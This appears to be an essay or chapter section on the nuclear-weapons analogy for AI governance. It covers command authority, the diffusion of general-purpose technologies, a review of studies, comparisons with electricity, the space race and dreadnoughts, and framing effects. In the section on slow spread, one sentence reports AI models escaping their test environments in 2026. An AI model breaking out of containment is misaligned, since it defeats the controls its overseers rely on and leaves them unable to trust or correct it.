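In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) examines three parts of the nuclear comparison that she thinks others have neglected: command authority, safety and the Manhattan Project as a model. On command authority, she starts from the American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone. The head of a leading AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually help people harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility.

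She also sees where the comparison fails. A missile kills people directly, whereas a model causes harm later, when strangers misuse it on a large scale. She quotes the *Foreign Affairs* essay's claim that the nuclear world has nothing like "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

Another difference is that the United States has one president but several AI companies. In the earlier example, five laboratories each had a 10 percent chance of misjudging a dangerous system, which made the chance that at least one would do so 41 percent. If each laboratory also needed approval from a second person who was equally fallible but judged independently, its chance of a mistake would fall to 1 percent, and the combined risk to about 5 percent. If only one laboratory adopted the rule, the combined risk would still be about 35 percent. Two executives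 of the same company rarely judge independently, so a second approver from outside the company would reduce the risk more than one from inside.

The Manhattan Project is a poor model for the AI industry. It had one customer, one kind of device to deliver and no income to lose by working in secret. An AI company sells access to its models and uses the revenue to build the next ones, so a government that imposed wartime secrecy would also have to replace that revenue. Those who call for a new Manhattan Project want to speed up development, while Gibbons wants to gain time for the American government to deal with the dangers.

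Because private developers build AI, any treaty between governments would need domestic laws behind it. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A government also has the most power to act at home, although domestic rules will not stop people from downloading a foreign model.

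### Slow spread and the sudden winner

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through their economies, which takes decades. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he tests this on past industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the large number of mechanical engineers the United States trained and to the spread of machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in important branches of electronics, but the United States made wider use of computers.

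Electricity shows why a general-purpose technology takes so long to spread. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but the economist Paul David found that electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. They took about two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The biggest gains came when they rebuilt their factories with a small motor on each machine.

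The Modern War Institute essay warns, citing Ding, that the nuclear comparison may exaggerate how quickly superintelligence would take effect. If AI spreads as electricity did, having the best model a few months before rivals matters little, and a government gains more from training people to use AI than from rushing to release the next system. This weakens the case for giving up safety to stay ahead.

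Ding's evidence concerns economic power, however, and a weapon doesn't need to spread through an economy. The United States needed only a few bombs and trained crews to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and one team with a good enough model might be able to shut down a rival's power grid. The technologies Ding studied also couldn't plan their own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but people who expect rapid change think advanced AI could do much of that work, though people would still have to do the construction. Ding's history is therefore good evidence against a sudden winner if AI remains a tool that people must learn to use, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence.

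Slow spread would also make AI harder to control in one respect, because a danger that builds gradually may never produce a shock like the one that led to the Baruch Plan. The *Foreign Affairs* essay points out that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. The escapes of AI models from their test environments in 2026 alarmed officials in Washington, but the incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not yet done large-scale damage, so they are unlikely to sustain political pressure for years of oversight.

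*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, compares AI with nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. It warns that treating AI as a sudden attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Someone who expects a single catastrophe may neglect harm that accumulates in the meantime. But the warning doesn't rule out a sudden catastrophe, and a government can prepare for both kinds of harm.

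### What an imperfect comparison can supply

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language studies that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history, and selected 43. She finds that the studies use the comparison as a source of concepts, warnings and bold options, as well as policies to copy. Most public criticism assumes that the purpose of the comparison is to find a policy to copy, but she argues that the other three uses don't require the two technologies to be very similar.

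Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and the security dilemma, help writers explain both how AI resembles nuclear weapons and how it differs. Comparing the proposal to deter AI projects through sabotage with mutual assured destruction, for instance, makes it easier to identify what the proposal lacks. Researchers can also adapt these concepts. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reached its surprising result about safety research by combining the security dilemma with economic models of patent races.

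Toby Ord's 2022 study of the Manhattan Project describes how Soviet spies defeated the project's security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because rivals would learn the key ideas and stay close behind. In a 2015 study, Katja Grace examines Leo Szilard's attempts to persuade other physicists to keep their fission work secret, and judges his success limited or ambiguous at best.

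The *Foreign Affairs* essay also warns that people who want to copy the nuclear order give it too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, backed by promises of protection and threats to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland were put off by the cost, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb enough to build it anyway. Anyone who models an AI treaty on the Non-Proliferation Treaty should therefore ask who would supply the pressure and the protection.

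Nuclear history also makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Even before the Baruch Plan, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider international control of atomic energy. A proposal for an international body to own the world's most powerful AI chips would be no more radical than Bohr's.

Hatz is right about bold options, but a warning from nuclear history applies to AI only if the same cause of failure is present in both fields. Ord's warning meets this condition, because a thief can copy a model far more easily than a plutonium plant. A warning based on the weaknesses of nuclear inspectors might not, if AI inspectors had better tools or less to inspect.

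Hatz's selection of studies also limits what her review can show. She excluded work that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so most of the researchers in her sample already considered nuclear history worth studying. The review shows that they learn something from it, but not that they learn more than they would from aviation or chemical weapons. Hatz notes that researchers shifted from studying the 1940s to studying later treaties and inspections as AI advanced, and that the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than they can publish.

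### Electricity, the Moon and the dreadnought

Other histories lead to different expectations about AI.

| Comparison | Main motive | Who gains | How the contest ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Profit | Countries that use it widely, over decades | It becomes an ordinary part of the economy |
| Space race | Prestige | The first to reach a visible goal | Interest fades after the goal |
| Dreadnought race | Fear of losing control of the sea | The side that can keep paying | One side gives up, or war breaks out |
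| Nuclear race | Fear of attack | Neither, once both can retaliate | Agreed limits, then deep cuts when the rivalry ends |

Bhaskar Chakravorti argued in Foreign Policy that nuclear weapons are a better main comparison for AI than electricity, because AI poses systemic risks and requires coordination, according to a summary by Libnanews (2026). He also sees the same early pattern of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions in AI and nuclear weapons. Speculation and inadequate institutions do little to support his choice, since speculators also invested heavily in railways and electricity before governments knew how to regulate them. Systemic risk is a better reason to prefer the nuclear comparison.

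Comparing AI to the space race draws attention to prestige as a motive. In a 2022 study that Hatz reviews, Barnhart suggests that the desire for status may also drive the United States and China in AI. Governments that compete for prestige spend heavily to be first at something visible and then lose interest. NASA received more than 4 percent of American federal spending in 1966 but only about 1 percent in 1975, six years after the first Moon landing. AI companies are unlikely to lose interest after reaching AGI, because they could sell it.

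In 1906 Britain launched the dreadnought, a new kind of battleship that made every older one outdated. That included the ships in Britain's own much larger fleet, so Germany could start the new contest almost level. A new training method could similarly wipe out much of an AI company's lead. Britain kept outbuilding Germany, which gave priority to its army from about 1912, but the two were at war by 1914. Private builders can also spread an arms race through foreign sales. Brazil ordered dreadnoughts from British shipyards, and Argentina and Chile responded by ordering their own.

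Each comparison fits part of the evidence. AI companies compete for customers, as electricity firms did, and they depend on continued funding from investors, much as the dreadnought race depended on continued funding. The comparisons differ most clearly in what they suggest will happen to the leader. If the best model keeps changing hands and the countries that use AI most widely grow fastest, electricity will have been the best guide. None of the four will have been a good guide if one developer gains the power to disarm its rivals, which even the American nuclear monopoly did not provide.

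### Whether the comparison changes minds

Gibbons believes that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. This view assumes that how people describe AI affects what they decide. Hatz's review reports no experiment on whether comparing AI with nuclear weapons changes the policies people support. A 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gives some indirect evidence about talk of an AI race. On average, respondents weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China and that it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so many people apparently do not regard racing and cooperating as alternatives.

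Experiments on other topics have had conflicting results on whether metaphors change people's opinions. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in an imaginary city. Readers whose report described crime as a beast were more likely to recommend tougher policing than those whose report described it as a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2014 and found no effect from the metaphor.

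Historical comparisons may influence officials more than a single word influences the public. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used records and interviews to study how President Johnson's advisers decided to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. Many of them had in mind the Korean War, when China intervened after American forces advanced towards its border. Khong argues that this memory helps explain why they chose to fight but preferred gradual bombing to a heavier attack that might have brought China in again. Some of the internal memoranda he used became available only years after the decisions, and few comparable records of how American or Chinese leaders discuss AI in private are public yet.
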